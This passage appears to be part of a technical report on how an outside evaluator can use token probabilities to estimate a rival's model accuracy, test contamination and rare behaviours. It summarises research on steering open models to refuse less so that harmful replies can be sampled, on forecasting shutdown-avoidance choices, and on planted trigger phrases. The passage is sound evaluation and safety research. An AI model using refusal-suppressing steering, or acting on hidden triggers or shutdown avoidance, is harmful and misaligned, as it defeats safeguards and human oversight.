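Many tests ask several questions about the same passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. Each additional question about a passage therefore adds less information than an independent question would. Miller calculated the standard error for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and got 0.44 points when he treated the questions as independent and 1.34 when he allowed for the grouping. Reading exact probabilities does not solve this problem, so the evaluator still has to allow for the grouping when calculating the standard error.

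Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero so that the model gives the same answer every time. On true-or-false questions, this turns every probability of success above one half into certain success and every probability below it into certain failure. In the 500-question example, the variance between questions would double from 0.125 to 0.25, and the standard error would again be 0.0224, which only adding questions could reduce. Lowering the temperature can also change the score itself. In one of Miller's examples, it raises the average from two thirds to three quarters.

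### Estimating the probabilities by sampling

If an interface returns only text, an evaluator can estimate a token's probability by sampling repeatedly and counting how often the token appears. An appendix to *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measures how well this works. The paper is mainly about proving that one model derives from another. Models retain recent training text better, so a derived model should give higher probabilities to text from late in the original model's training. The appendix tries this test without direct access to the probabilities.

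They used OLMo-7B, an open model whose training data is public, and about 3 million passages from that data. They gave the model the first 16 tokens of each passage, sampled the next token up to 16 times, and counted how often it matched the real one. They then ranked the passages by this estimate and by the true logprob. The correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 when they agree perfectly, was 0.71 with one sample per passage, 0.85 with four and 0.92 with 16. The provenance test found a connection even with one sample per passage, with a p-value (the chance of a result at least this strong if there were no connection) of 0.00016.

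This result is encouraging for tests that average over millions of passages, where errors in individual estimates largely cancel, but it is less informative about the probability of any one answer. The standard error of an estimate from N samples is √(p(1 − p)/N), so estimating a probability of 0.3 with a standard error of 0.05 takes about 84 samples. A token with a probability of 0.001 has a 98% chance of never appearing in 16 samples, which leaves its logprob unknown. Rarer events need the methods in the next section.

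Sampling works better on a long answer if the interface lets the evaluator supply the beginning of the reply. In the previous section, model X gave each of 20 correct tokens a probability of 0.7, and model Y gave each 0.8. If the evaluator sampled 50 complete answers from each model, most likely all of them would be wrong. The evaluator could instead supply the correct tokens before each position and sample the next token 16 times, which takes 320 short queries per model. The estimated logprob of the whole answer would then have a standard error of about 0.73 for X and 0.56 for Y. The true logprobs differ by 2.67, nearly three times the standard error of the difference, so the evaluator would usually see that Y is better.

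The price of these queries depends on the interface's rules. Kuditipudi and colleagues estimated that running their test on GPT-4.1 mini, with one token sampled at each of 56 million positions, would cost about $179 at May 2025 prices. Half of that is for output, so a minimum output of 16 tokens, like the one OpenAI later applied to GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter, would raise the total to about $1,500.

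### Models that reason before they answer

Miller limits the use of exact probabilities to tests without written reasoning, and recommends repeated sampling for the rest. For a model that reasons, the probability of answer y to question q is a sum over every reasoning trace r (the text it could write before answering):

P(y | q) = Σᵣ P(r | q) × P(y | q, r)

Nobody can compute this sum, because there are far too many possible traces. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) describes *self-consistency*, a method that approximates the sum by sampling several traces and choosing the answer that most of them reach. An evaluator can also use these samples to estimate the model's success rate, by taking the fraction of traces that reach the correct answer. If the true rate is p and there are m traces, the variance of the estimate is p(1 − p)/m, as *A Theoretical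 Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning* (Zhou, Tan and colleagues, 2025) shows.

If the interface reports probabilities for the final answer, the evaluator can do better by averaging g(r), the probability of the correct answer after trace r. The average is still right in expectation, and its variance is Var(g)/m. This is never larger than the variance from counting, because

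p(1 − p) = Var(g) + E[g(1 − g)]

and the last term cannot be negative. The equation is Miller's split again, with traces in place of questions. Statisticians call the technique Rao–Blackwellization. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) uses it to measure how far apart two models' distributions are. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) uses it to estimate how uncertain a model is about its next several tokens, and reports that two to four sampled continuations gave stable results.

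How much an evaluator gains depends on when the model makes up its mind. In each row below, the model's overall success rate is 0.6 and the evaluator samples ten traces:

| Probability of the correct answer after the trace | Standard error from counting answers | Standard error from averaging probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.6 | 0.155 | 0 |
| 0.9 after half the traces, 0.3 after the others | 0.155 | 0.095 |
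| 1 after 60% of the traces, 0 after the others | 0.155 | 0.155 |

In the last row, each trace already determines the answer, so the evaluator learns nothing more from the probability than from the text, and there is no gain.

Real reasoning models are probably close to the last row on most questions, because a trace that works through a calculation usually states the result before the final answer begins. *How Chain-of-Thought Works?* (2025) found that written reasoning leads models to concentrate their probability on fewer next tokens, in an analysis focused on the phrase "answer is". If the choice of trace accounts for 90% of the chance variation in the 500-question example, reading the final probabilities after one trace per question reduces the standard error only from 0.0224 to 0.0218. If it accounts for 20%, the standard error falls to 0.0173. An evaluator can learn which case applies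 by running a small pilot and checking how many of the final probabilities are close to 0 or 1.

Reading the probability earlier, before the trace has determined the answer, can underestimate what the model can do. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) follows how a model's distribution over final answers changes from one point in the trace to the next. If the evaluator interrupts the model halfway and makes it answer, the resulting probability may be far below the success rate of a model that finishes its reasoning. Averaging more traces doesn't correct the difference.

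Zhou and colleagues estimate an answer's probability by adding up the probabilities of each distinct sampled trace that leads to it. If only four short traces lead to the answer, the sum is exact as soon as each has appeared once. On four sets of mathematics problems, a version of this method that also discards unlikely traces matched the accuracy of self-consistency with at most half as many samples.

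But they aim to pick the best answer, which only requires that the sums rank the answers correctly. When the traces are long, the sums are of little use to an evaluator who wants the success rate itself. A trace of 1,000 tokens with an average probability of 0.8 each has a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁷, so even a million such traces cover almost none of the total probability.

Another advantage of averaging g(r) is that it needs probabilities only for the answer, so it can work even if the developer hides the reasoning.

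### Predicting correctness from follow-up questions

Grading answers sometimes takes much more work than collecting them. If a test asks for laboratory procedures, a specialist may need an hour to judge each answer. *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries* (Sam, Finzi and Kolter, 2025) describes a way to estimate which answers are correct without grading them all.

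After the model answers a question, they ask it about 50 yes-or-no questions, such as "Do you think your answer is correct?", and record the probability of "yes" for each. They then use graded answers to train a simple linear formula that predicts correctness from these probabilities and a few related figures. They measure its success by AUROC, the chance that the formula gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one; random guessing would score 0.5.

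| Test | Llama 3 (3B, 8B, 70B) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (general knowledge) | 0.96, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| SQuAD (reading) | 0.96, 0.95, 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| WinoGrande (common sense) | 0.54, 0.53, 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | not reported | 0.77 | 0.73 |

The method does very well on two tests with Llama 3, whose weights are public. It is much weaker with the two closed models, and simpler methods based on sampling several answers did slightly better on Natural Questions. For most of the models, it hardly beats guessing on WinoGrande. All the models are several generations old, and Sam and colleagues did not test models that reason at length before answering.

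The model's replies also shouldn't be taken as self-knowledge, because replacing the follow-up questions with unrelated sentences still produced useful predictions, though usually worse ones. The formula relies on statistical patterns that accompany errors, and those patterns can differ between models. A formula trained on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 reached 0.83 on the 70-billion-parameter version, but Sam and colleagues report no such transfer between developers. An evaluator who trained a formula on a domestic model would therefore need to check it against graded answers from the foreign one.

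Those graded answers can also correct the estimate. Suppose the evaluator grades 200 answers chosen at random and uses the formula to predict scores for another 5,000. The estimate is the average prediction for the 5,000, plus the average of true score minus predicted score for the 200. If half the answers are correct and the formula explains half the variance in correctness, the standard error is 0.0255, compared with 0.0354 from the 200 graded answers alone. Without the formula, the specialist would have to grade about 385 answers for the same precision. Under standard assumptions about how the predictions are distributed, an AUROC of 0.95 corresponds to explaining roughly half the variance. An AUROC of 0.68 corresponds to about a tenth, which would lower the standard error only to 0.0336.

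This saves the specialist's time but requires many more queries, about 265,000 in the example. Asking fewer follow-up questions reduces that number. On SQuAD with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, five to ten follow-up questions gave an AUROC of around 0.90, compared with 0.95 for the full set. If the interface doesn't return probabilities, the evaluator can estimate them by sampling. Sam and colleagues found that this lowered AUROC by less than 0.02 for GPT-3.5 on HaluEval, a test of detecting false statements. However, the method's AUROC there was only 0.59 with the real probabilities, so it had little room to fall.

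### Surprisal on fresh text

Another proxy needs even fewer queries and uses no test questions. The evaluator collects text that appeared after the model's training ended, such as news reports, research papers or computer code, and uses text scoring to measure the text's surprisal under the model. New text should have lower surprisal under a model that has learned more about the world and language. One query returns a probability for each of several hundred tokens, whereas one test question returns a single mark. The rival also learns nothing about which dangers the evaluator is investigating, since the text is public and harmless.

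To compare models that divide text into different tokens, the evaluator adds up the surprisal of the whole passage and divides by the number of characters. For example, if model A splits a 1,000-character passage into 250 tokens with an average surprisal of 2.2 nats, the total is 550 nats. Dividing by the natural logarithm of 2 converts this to about 793 bits, or 0.79 bits per character. If model B splits the same passage into 200 tokens with an average of 2.6 nats, the total is 520 nats, which comes to 0.75 bits per character. Model B predicts the passage better, although its average surprisal per token is higher.

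The evaluator then scores the same text with models whose benchmark results are known, fits a line relating those results to surprisal, and reads off the predicted result for the rival's model. Scoring more text can't make this prediction more precise than the fit allows. If the known models scatter around the line by three percentage points, the error will stay at about three points or more.

The evidence for such a relationship is mixed. Training loss tracked performance on most of the question sets that Du and colleagues used, but on the rest it did not predict performance until it reached their threshold. Zhao and colleagues also found a split between retrained models that training loss did not show. Surprisal is therefore better for forecasting an average over many tests than for forecasting a particular dangerous skill.

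The evaluator should also use text close to the subject of the benchmark, because a model trained mainly on Chinese may do badly at predicting English news and well at predicting mathematics. Later training to hold conversations and follow instructions can make a model worse at predicting ordinary prose without making it less capable. Surprisal also leaves out whatever a model gains from reasoning or using tools. It is most informative about base models, which have not had this later training and are available mainly as published weights.

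### Low surprisal as a sign of a leaked test

An evaluator can use surprisal on published test questions to check for contamination, which means that the test has leaked into the model's training data. If the model was trained on those questions, their surprisal will usually be lower than that of new questions of the same kind.

Low surprisal alone is weak evidence that a model has seen a text before, because some text is easy for any model to predict. A question that quotes a famous speech has low surprisal even if the question is new. This natural variation can hide the effects of training. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested whether a 6.9-billion-parameter model from the open Pythia family assigned higher probability to its later training text than to its earlier training text. Using only that model's probabilities on 20 million tokens, they found no significant effect (p = 0.21). When they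 subtracted the logprobs of a second Pythia model of the same size, which had trained on nearly the same data in a different order, the p-value fell to 8 × 10⁻²⁰.

The p-value depended heavily on the reference model. It was 0.0012 with the smallest Pythia model they tried (160 million parameters) and 0.0079 with Meta's Llama 3 8B. In other experiments, the researchers also detected the effect from raw probabilities, but needed about ten times as many queries. All the text in these experiments was in the training data, so the effect was subtler than the difference between seen and unseen questions. Both comparisons need a good reference model, but an evaluator of a closed foreign model is unlikely to have one nearly identical to it. A benchmark also has far fewer than 20 million tokens.

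A practical check compares how well two models predict published and newly written questions. Suppose the rival's model scores 0.90 bits per character on the published questions and 1.10 on new ones in the same style. An older model, whose training ended before the test came out, scores 1.12 and 1.15. The older model's gap of 0.03 shows that the published questions are slightly easier to predict. The rival's gap of 0.20 is much larger, which suggests that its model has seen them. The check works only while the new questions stay private. Kuditipudi and colleagues note, about a related method from 2021, that once the comparison set is public, a developer can train on it and close the gap.

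The order of the questions can provide stronger evidence. The evaluator scores the questions as one long text in the published order and in 99 random orders. If the published order was itself random, a model that has never seen the test has a 1 in 100 chance of giving it the lowest surprisal. Oren and colleagues built a test on this idea in 2023, which Sam and colleagues cite for checking contamination. It needs no reference model, and the evaluator can set the rate of false alarms in advance. If the file groups its questions by subject, the evaluator has to shuffle them within each subject, because any model predicts related questions better when they are together.

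A clean result on these checks is weaker evidence than an alarm. The order test misses a model trained on the questions one at a time or in a shuffled file. Both checks can miss a model trained on translations or paraphrases, or trained on the test just once, early in a long run. An alarm doesn't show how much the leak raised the score, since the training data may have included the questions without the answers. To measure that, the evaluator has to compare the model's accuracy on the published questions with its accuracy on new ones of equal difficulty.

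## Estimating behaviour too rare to appear in a test

Some behaviour is too rare to appear in an ordinary test but still occurs regularly in a service that answers millions of requests a day. An evaluator who can collect only a few thousand replies from a rival's model can sometimes use token probabilities to estimate how often such behaviour occurs.

Evaluators can practise by estimating how often a model does something harmless, such as mentioning a penguin when asked to describe a morning in a city park. The arithmetic is the same as for a dangerous behaviour, and the rival learns nothing sensitive from the queries.

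### What a clean test rules out

Suppose the evaluator samples 1,000 descriptions and finds no penguin. If each description includes one with probability p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.003. The evaluator can say with 95% confidence that p is below 0.003, or about 3,000 descriptions in every million. For n samples without the event, the upper bound is about 3/n, because −ln(0.05) is about 3. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million samples without a penguin.

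The bound applies to the service, including any nucleus sampling, which can keep "penguin" out of the replies altogether. Text scoring would show the model's own probability for "penguin", which matters if the rival later changes the sampling rule.

The same average rate can also arise in very different ways. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) defines a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that one sampled response to it shows a given behaviour. Suppose penguins appear in one reply out of 10,000. Every prompt might have an elicitation probability of 0.0001, or one prompt in 10,000 might produce a penguin every time and the others never. A test that samples one reply to each of many random prompts can't distinguish these cases. But in the second case, anyone who finds one of the prompts that work can get a penguin every time they use it.

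### Scoring one chosen text

For a single prompt, text scoring takes the least compute. The evaluator writes a reply that shows the behaviour, such as "A penguin waddles past the fountain", and asks for its probability. If the logprob is −18.4, the probability is about 10⁻⁸. Direct sampling would take about 100 million replies, on average, to produce that sentence once.

The result is only a lower bound on the elicitation probability, just as the score for one reference answer understates a model's chance of success. Adding the probabilities of other sentences raises the bound, but no sentence can be the beginning of another, or some replies would be counted twice. Two hundred sentences with an average probability of 10⁻⁸ raise the bound to 2 × 10⁻⁶, but sentences nobody thought of may still account for most of the total probability. A high score therefore shows that the behaviour is a real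 possibility, but a low score is only weak evidence that it is unlikely. The evaluator also has to take a figure like 10⁻⁸ largely on trust, since checking it by sampling would take far too many queries.

Jones and colleagues also used a shortcut that gives larger numbers. The evaluator supplies the start of the reply, "This morning in the park, a", and looks up only the probability that the next word is "penguin". A result of 0.002 would be the risk from a user who can also write the start of the model's reply. For other users, the evaluator has to multiply it by the probability that the model writes those opening words itself. If that probability is 0.0001, the bound is 2 × 10⁻⁷.

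### Importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates the whole elicitation probability without listing the possible texts. The evaluator draws replies from a second model, the proposal, which shows the behaviour more often, and then corrects for the difference. In Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, the estimate from k sampled replies is

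P̂ = (1/k) × Σᵢ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Here p(xᵢ) is the probability of reply xᵢ under the target model (the one under test), q(xᵢ) is its probability under the proposal, and h(xᵢ) is 1 if the reply shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. If the proposal writes a reply 300 times as often as the target does, that reply gets a weight of 1/300. The estimate is right on average as long as the proposal can write every reply in which the target would show the behaviour.

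Suppose the prompt is "Name an animal" and the behaviour is naming a flightless bird:

| Reply | Target model, p | Proposal, q | p / q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penguin | 0.0008 | 0.3 | 0.00267 |
| Ostrich | 0.0002 | 0.2 | 0.001 |
| Any other animal | 0.999 | 0.5 | not needed |

The true probability is 0.001. If ten draws from the proposal give three penguins, two ostriches and five other animals, the estimate is (3 × 0.00267 + 2 × 0.001) / 10, which is 0.001. Another ten draws could give a different estimate, but with 100 draws the standard error is only 0.00012. Direct sampling would need about 75,000 draws to match that.

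A poor proposal can be worse than none. Suppose it produces an ostrich in half of draws but a penguin in only one in 10,000, and the ratio for a penguin is 8. In 100 draws there is a 99% chance that no penguin appears, and the estimate comes out near 0.0002, a fifth of the true value. The 50 or so ostriches all have the same small ratio, so nothing in the data looks wrong. In the remaining 1% of cases, a single penguin raises the estimate to about 0.08, which is 80 times too high. The estimate is correct on average over many repetitions, but the evaluator usually has only one set of draws.

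### What repeated sampling found in open models

Angell and colleagues, at New York University and Columbia, used this method on five open-weight models, including Qwen2.5-7B from China. They first measured the problem directly, by sampling 10,000 replies at temperature 1 to each of 313 harmful requests from a benchmark called StrongREJECT. They did not use any jailbreak (wording designed to defeat a model's safety training). A smaller model trained as a judge decided which replies were harmful.

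| Model | Requests with a harmful reply, one output at temperature 0 | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of samples also changed which model looked safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B did at lower sample counts, but to more requests with over 1,000 samples per request.

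With so many samples, even a very accurate judge can produce high figures. If it wrongly flagged one safe reply in 10,000, a perfectly safe model would have at least one false alarm on 63% of requests. But if the judge's errors are equally likely for every model and request, Olmo-3-7B's figure of 17.9% means the judge raises at most about one false alarm in 50,000 replies. False alarms could then account for at most 18% of the requests for Llama-3.1-8B, well short of the 74.0% in the table.

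Angell and colleagues built their proposals using activation steering, which changes the numbers inside a model while it runs. They took the difference between each model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests as a direction associated with refusing. Removing part of the activations along that direction makes the model refuse less often, but removing too much makes its replies unlike the original model's, which increases the variance of the estimate.

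They brought the proposal closer to the target in two ways. At each token they could mix the steered model's probabilities with the original's, and after the first few tokens they could let the original model write the rest. They used trial samples on a tenth of the requests to choose the settings that gave the highest probability to the harmful replies the target would write.

The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Angell and colleagues report that 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. They also tested harmless prompts that encourage flattery or made-up answers, such as a question about the mating habits of a fictional tree-dwelling octopus, and needed about 5% as many samples as brute force.

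The comparison can't confirm the smallest estimates. A behaviour with a probability of one in 10,000 has a 37% chance of not appearing in 10,000 direct samples, and Angell and colleagues excluded requests for which direct sampling never produced the behaviour. One of their estimates for Phi-4 is 5 × 10⁻¹², far too small to check by sampling.

### When the rival keeps the weights

Importance sampling requires the probability of every sampled reply under the target model. The evaluator can compute this from published weights, but with a closed model the server has to score text that the evaluator submits. Steering the target requires access to its internals, so the evaluator of a closed model has to get the samples from another source or prompt the model to write them.

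| Source of the sampled replies | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|
| The target model, unchanged | Text |
| The target model, steered | Weights or equivalent internal access |
| The target model, given a prompt that asks for the behaviour | Text scoring |
| The evaluator's own model | Text scoring |
| The evaluator's own model for the opening, the target for the rest | Control over the start of the reply, and the opening's probability |

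For a behaviour such as mentioning a penguin, the easiest option is to ask the target for it. The evaluator samples replies to "Describe a morning in a city park and include a penguin", then computes each reply's probability under that prompt (q) and under the original prompt (p). Because the same model writes both kinds of reply, the two distributions may be fairly close. This method fails for the behaviours that matter most, because a model with safety training will usually refuse the modified prompt.

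The evaluator's own model won't refuse if its owner has removed its safety training, but it writes differently from the rival's, which increases the number of samples needed. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that an accurate estimate takes roughly e^D samples, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) applies this result to rare events. D is then the average, over the rival model's replies that show the behaviour, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each reply is under the rival's model (given that the behaviour occurs) than under the evaluator's.

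Differences between the two models add up from token to token, so D grows with the length of the reply:

| Average difference per token, in nats | Samples for 20 tokens | Samples for 100 tokens | Samples for 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.5 | 7 | 55 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 150 | 22,000 |
| 0.1 | 7 | 22,000 | 490 million |
| 0.3 | 400 | 10¹³ | 10²⁶ |

These figures are thresholds, and a precise estimate takes more samples because the variance grows even faster than e^D. If every proposal reply shows the behaviour and the logarithms of the ratios are normally distributed, the variance of one weighted sample is (e^(2D) − 1) times the square of the true probability. With D = 2, a standard error of 10% of the true probability then takes about 5,400 samples.

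The same formula shows when the evaluator's own model is worth using. Direct sampling uses the target as its own proposal, so D is ln(1/P) and e^D is 1/P. For a behaviour with a probability of one in a million, the evaluator's model helps only if D is below 13.8, or less than 0.07 nats per token over a 200-token reply. The evaluator can roughly estimate the difference beforehand by sampling ordinary replies from the target and comparing their logprobs under both models. This requires only the logprobs of the sampled tokens, but the models may agree much less on rare replies than on ordinary ones.

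Too few samples usually give an estimate that is too low. A bound in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* implies that when the sample size is well below e^D, the estimate will probably be far below the truth, unless the log-ratios vary widely around their average. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (Sanz-Alonso, 2016) derives minimum sample sizes from several other measures of distance, so the problem isn't specific to D. An evaluator who used a poorly matched model could wrongly conclude that a dangerous behaviour almost never occurs.

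The evaluator needs fewer samples if the two models share the writing. Suppose the evaluator's model writes only the first 10 tokens, with a difference of 0.3 nats per token, and the rival's model writes the rest. The ratio then covers only the opening, which contributes a factor of e³, or about 20. If the rival's model goes on to mention a penguin half the time, the threshold is around 40 samples instead of 10²⁶. This works best when the opening determines whether the behaviour follows, as it often does with refusals. Angell and colleagues suggest building proposals from supplied openings and output logits, but leave this to future work.

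The method has three other problems. If the rival's model reasons before answering, the ratio has to cover the reasoning as well as the answer, even if the judge reads only the answer. The method can't be used if the server hides the reasoning or doesn't score it. The two models may also divide text into different tokens, so each has to score the complete text using its own tokens, which leaves a small error when a text can be divided in more than one way. Finally, to estimate a dangerous behaviour, the evaluator would have to send thousands of dangerous texts to a foreign server.

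Other methods use no second model. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) describes one that samples more often from promising openings. For example, if 1% of openings mention a bird and 2% of the continuations from those openings mention a penguin, those replies add 0.0002 to the estimated probability of mentioning a penguin. The evaluator samples the other openings less often and gives each result more weight. The method needs control over the start of the reply, but not token probabilities. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes a method that also works from outside the model, by moving through increasingly high severity thresholds.

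*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) covers importance sampling over complete texts and a method that repeatedly edits a completion and accepts or rejects each change. Angell and colleagues note that its experiments measured the readability of a small model's stories, a harmless stand-in. Each edit requires the model to generate more text, so the editing method would be expensive for an evaluator who pays for every query.

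### Forecasting the worst of many prompts

A precise estimate for one prompt may not hold for the same request in slightly different words. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of their requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. Some rewrites changed the estimated probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. The highest estimate for a request may be partly due to chance, but new samples confirmed the effect. On a subset of 100 requests, with 100 attempts per prompt, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful reply to 11% of the originals and 61% of the worst rewrites.

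Since nobody can test every prompt, Jones and colleagues use a small set of test prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set. They assume that both sets come from the same distribution. Their forecast for the highest among n prompts is Q(n), the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds.

#### The Gumbel-tail method

The method first converts each elicitation probability p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). A probability of 10⁻⁶ becomes −2.63 and a probability of 0.5 becomes 0.37. The score can be any number, and converting it back always gives a probability between 0 and 1.

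According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, the highest of many independent values tends to follow one of three distributions under fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues assume that the highest score follows one of these, the Gumbel distribution, for which the chance of a value no greater than x is exp(−exp(−(x − μ)/β)), where μ sets the distribution's position and β its spread.

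The chance of exceeding x is 1 minus this expression. For large x, the inner exponential is a small number ε, and 1 − exp(−ε) is approximately ε. The logarithm of the chance of exceeding x is therefore approximately −(x − μ)/β, which is a straight line in x. The upper tail of the individual scores has the same shape, with its own constants:

ln P(ψ > x) ≈ a·x + b, where a is negative

By definition, the chance of exceeding the forecast score is 1/n. Setting the left side to −ln n and solving for x gives the forecast score, and reversing the first step turns it into a probability:

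x(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

Q(n) = exp(−exp(−x(n)))

−ln Q(n) is therefore proportional to n^(1/a). Since a is negative, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln Q(n) by the same fraction. Jones and colleagues find a and b by fitting a line to the ten highest scores in the test.

For example, an evaluator might score the penguin sentence after 1,000 different requests for a description of a park. Suppose the fitted line gives 10⁻⁶ for the level that one prompt in 100 exceeds, and 10⁻⁵ for one in 1,000. The exponent has fallen from 6 to 5, so each further factor of ten multiplies it by 5/6:

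| Number of prompts | Exponent | Forecast for the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.00 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 | 5.00 | 0.00001 |
| 10,000 | 4.17 | 0.00007 |
| 100,000 | 3.47 | 0.0003 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.89 | 0.0013 |

The forecast is sensitive to the few prompts with the highest values. If the second value had been 2 × 10⁻⁵, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would be 0.0013, four times as high.

Small probabilities add up across many prompts. If 100,000 prompts each have a 0.00001 probability of eliciting a behaviour, there is a 63% chance that it will appear at least once. Jones and colleagues therefore forecast this combined risk as well as the risk from the worst prompt. They also forecast the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold.

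#### How well the forecasts did

The main experiment concerned instructions for making or handling 19 hazardous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. Jones and colleagues chose one fixed sentence per substance and measured the probability that a model would produce it after each prompt. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the corresponding base models, all now several generations old. They used results from 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000.

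They compared their Gumbel-tail method with a log-normal baseline, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores and extrapolates from it. The mean error was 1.7 powers of ten for the Gumbel-tail method and 2.4 for the baseline, so the forecasts were typically wrong by factors of about 50 and 250. The Gumbel-tail forecasts were too low in 34% of cases and the baseline forecasts in 72%. The baseline does worse because it relies on typical prompts, which reveal little about the extreme ones.

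Some forecasts had much larger errors than the average. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the Gumbel-tail forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. If that figure covers the same forecasts as the mean error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The forecasts were more accurate when they were based on more test prompts. The mean error was mostly around 2 with 100 test prompts, and between 1.2 and 1.5 with 1,000, depending on how many prompts the forecast covered.

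A fixed sentence captures only one wording of a behaviour, so a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku counted any reply containing a key term. It sampled at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 prompts, or over a million in total. The mean error fell to 0.17 powers of ten, and 75% of the forecasts were right about whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half. The method therefore seems to work for broader behaviours, but it requires sampling many replies, which text scoring avoids.

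Sampling also introduces a bias that text scoring doesn't have. Suppose 1,000 prompts all have a true elicitation probability of 0.001 and the evaluator samples 100 replies to each. Four or five of the prompts will produce two or more penguins by luck, so they will appear to have a probability of at least 0.02. A line fitted to the ten highest scores would mostly reflect noise. The evaluator should sample the top prompts again and use only the new results for them. Importance sampling would also reduce the noise, and Jones et al. and Angell et al. both suggest combining it with the forecast.

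The interface an evaluator needs depends on the behaviour. Estimating the probability of a fixed sentence requires text scoring. For a broad behaviour, the evaluator needs only the model's text output, but must run many more queries. A top-k report is enough for a question with two options. Jones and colleagues used such questions to test whether different system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to the model) would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose actions such as avoiding being shut down. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline.

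#### Why a foreign evaluator gets less from it

Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test prompts from past usage or a small trial release. A developer has those records, but a foreign evaluator has to invent prompts or collect them elsewhere. The evaluator's forecast then applies to prompts of that kind, which may not resemble what the rival's users send. The method also doesn't account for people who deliberately look for a weakness and change their prompts in response to the model's replies.

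The forecasts also went at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test. Jones and colleagues think the method could extend to billions of queries, but they had no practical way to check. For a related forecast, Angell and colleagues randomly assigned 30% of their 7,725 rewrites to testing and 70% to represent future use. If they assigned each rewrite separately, as their description suggests, nearly every original request had rewrites in both groups. In that case, their good results show that the forecast works for new wordings of the same requests, but not necessarily for new requests.

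Training can affect how predictable a model's rare behaviour is. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes how to train agents that aren't language models so that their worst result on many tasks can be forecast from just a few. Someone evaluating a rival's model doesn't control its training and can't assume that its failures are as predictable.

### Estimating from inside the model

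A planted trigger would break that pattern. Suppose a model writes about penguins whenever a prompt contains a secret phrase of 12 random tokens. The evaluator's test prompts would almost certainly never include the phrase, so their elicitation probabilities would not reveal this behaviour. Researchers have tried to estimate the probability of such rare inputs from a model's internal workings.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, called the problem low-probability estimation. The task is to estimate how often a prompt drawn at random from a specified distribution leads to a given output. To make the question testable, they used models with one, two and four layers, built prompts from independently drawn tokens, and took the single most likely token as the output. They ran about 4.3 billion random prompts for each combination of model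 and prompt distribution to find the true probabilities, then gave each method only 65,536 runs to estimate probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵.

Two of their methods use importance sampling over prompts instead of replies. They search for prompts that produce the target token, then correct the estimate for having favoured those prompts. Another, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, needs no such prompt. It records the model's final internal activations on ordinary prompts and splits each into two uncorrelated parts. Combining every first part with every second part turns 65,536 real activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the method counts how many of these would produce the target. This assumes that the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

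Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling did best. They still thought the internal approach worth pursuing, because searching for an example can be hopeless even when the probability is easy to estimate. If a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody can find an input that gives a chosen hash, but treating the output as random gives an estimate of that hash's probability.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) ranked the methods differently on the same tests. The search methods often found no example of the rarest outputs and so estimated their probability as zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which removed the zeros. An evaluator of a real model couldn't make this adjustment, because they don't yet know the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu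 scored the unadjusted estimates, using a measure that stays finite when an estimate is zero.

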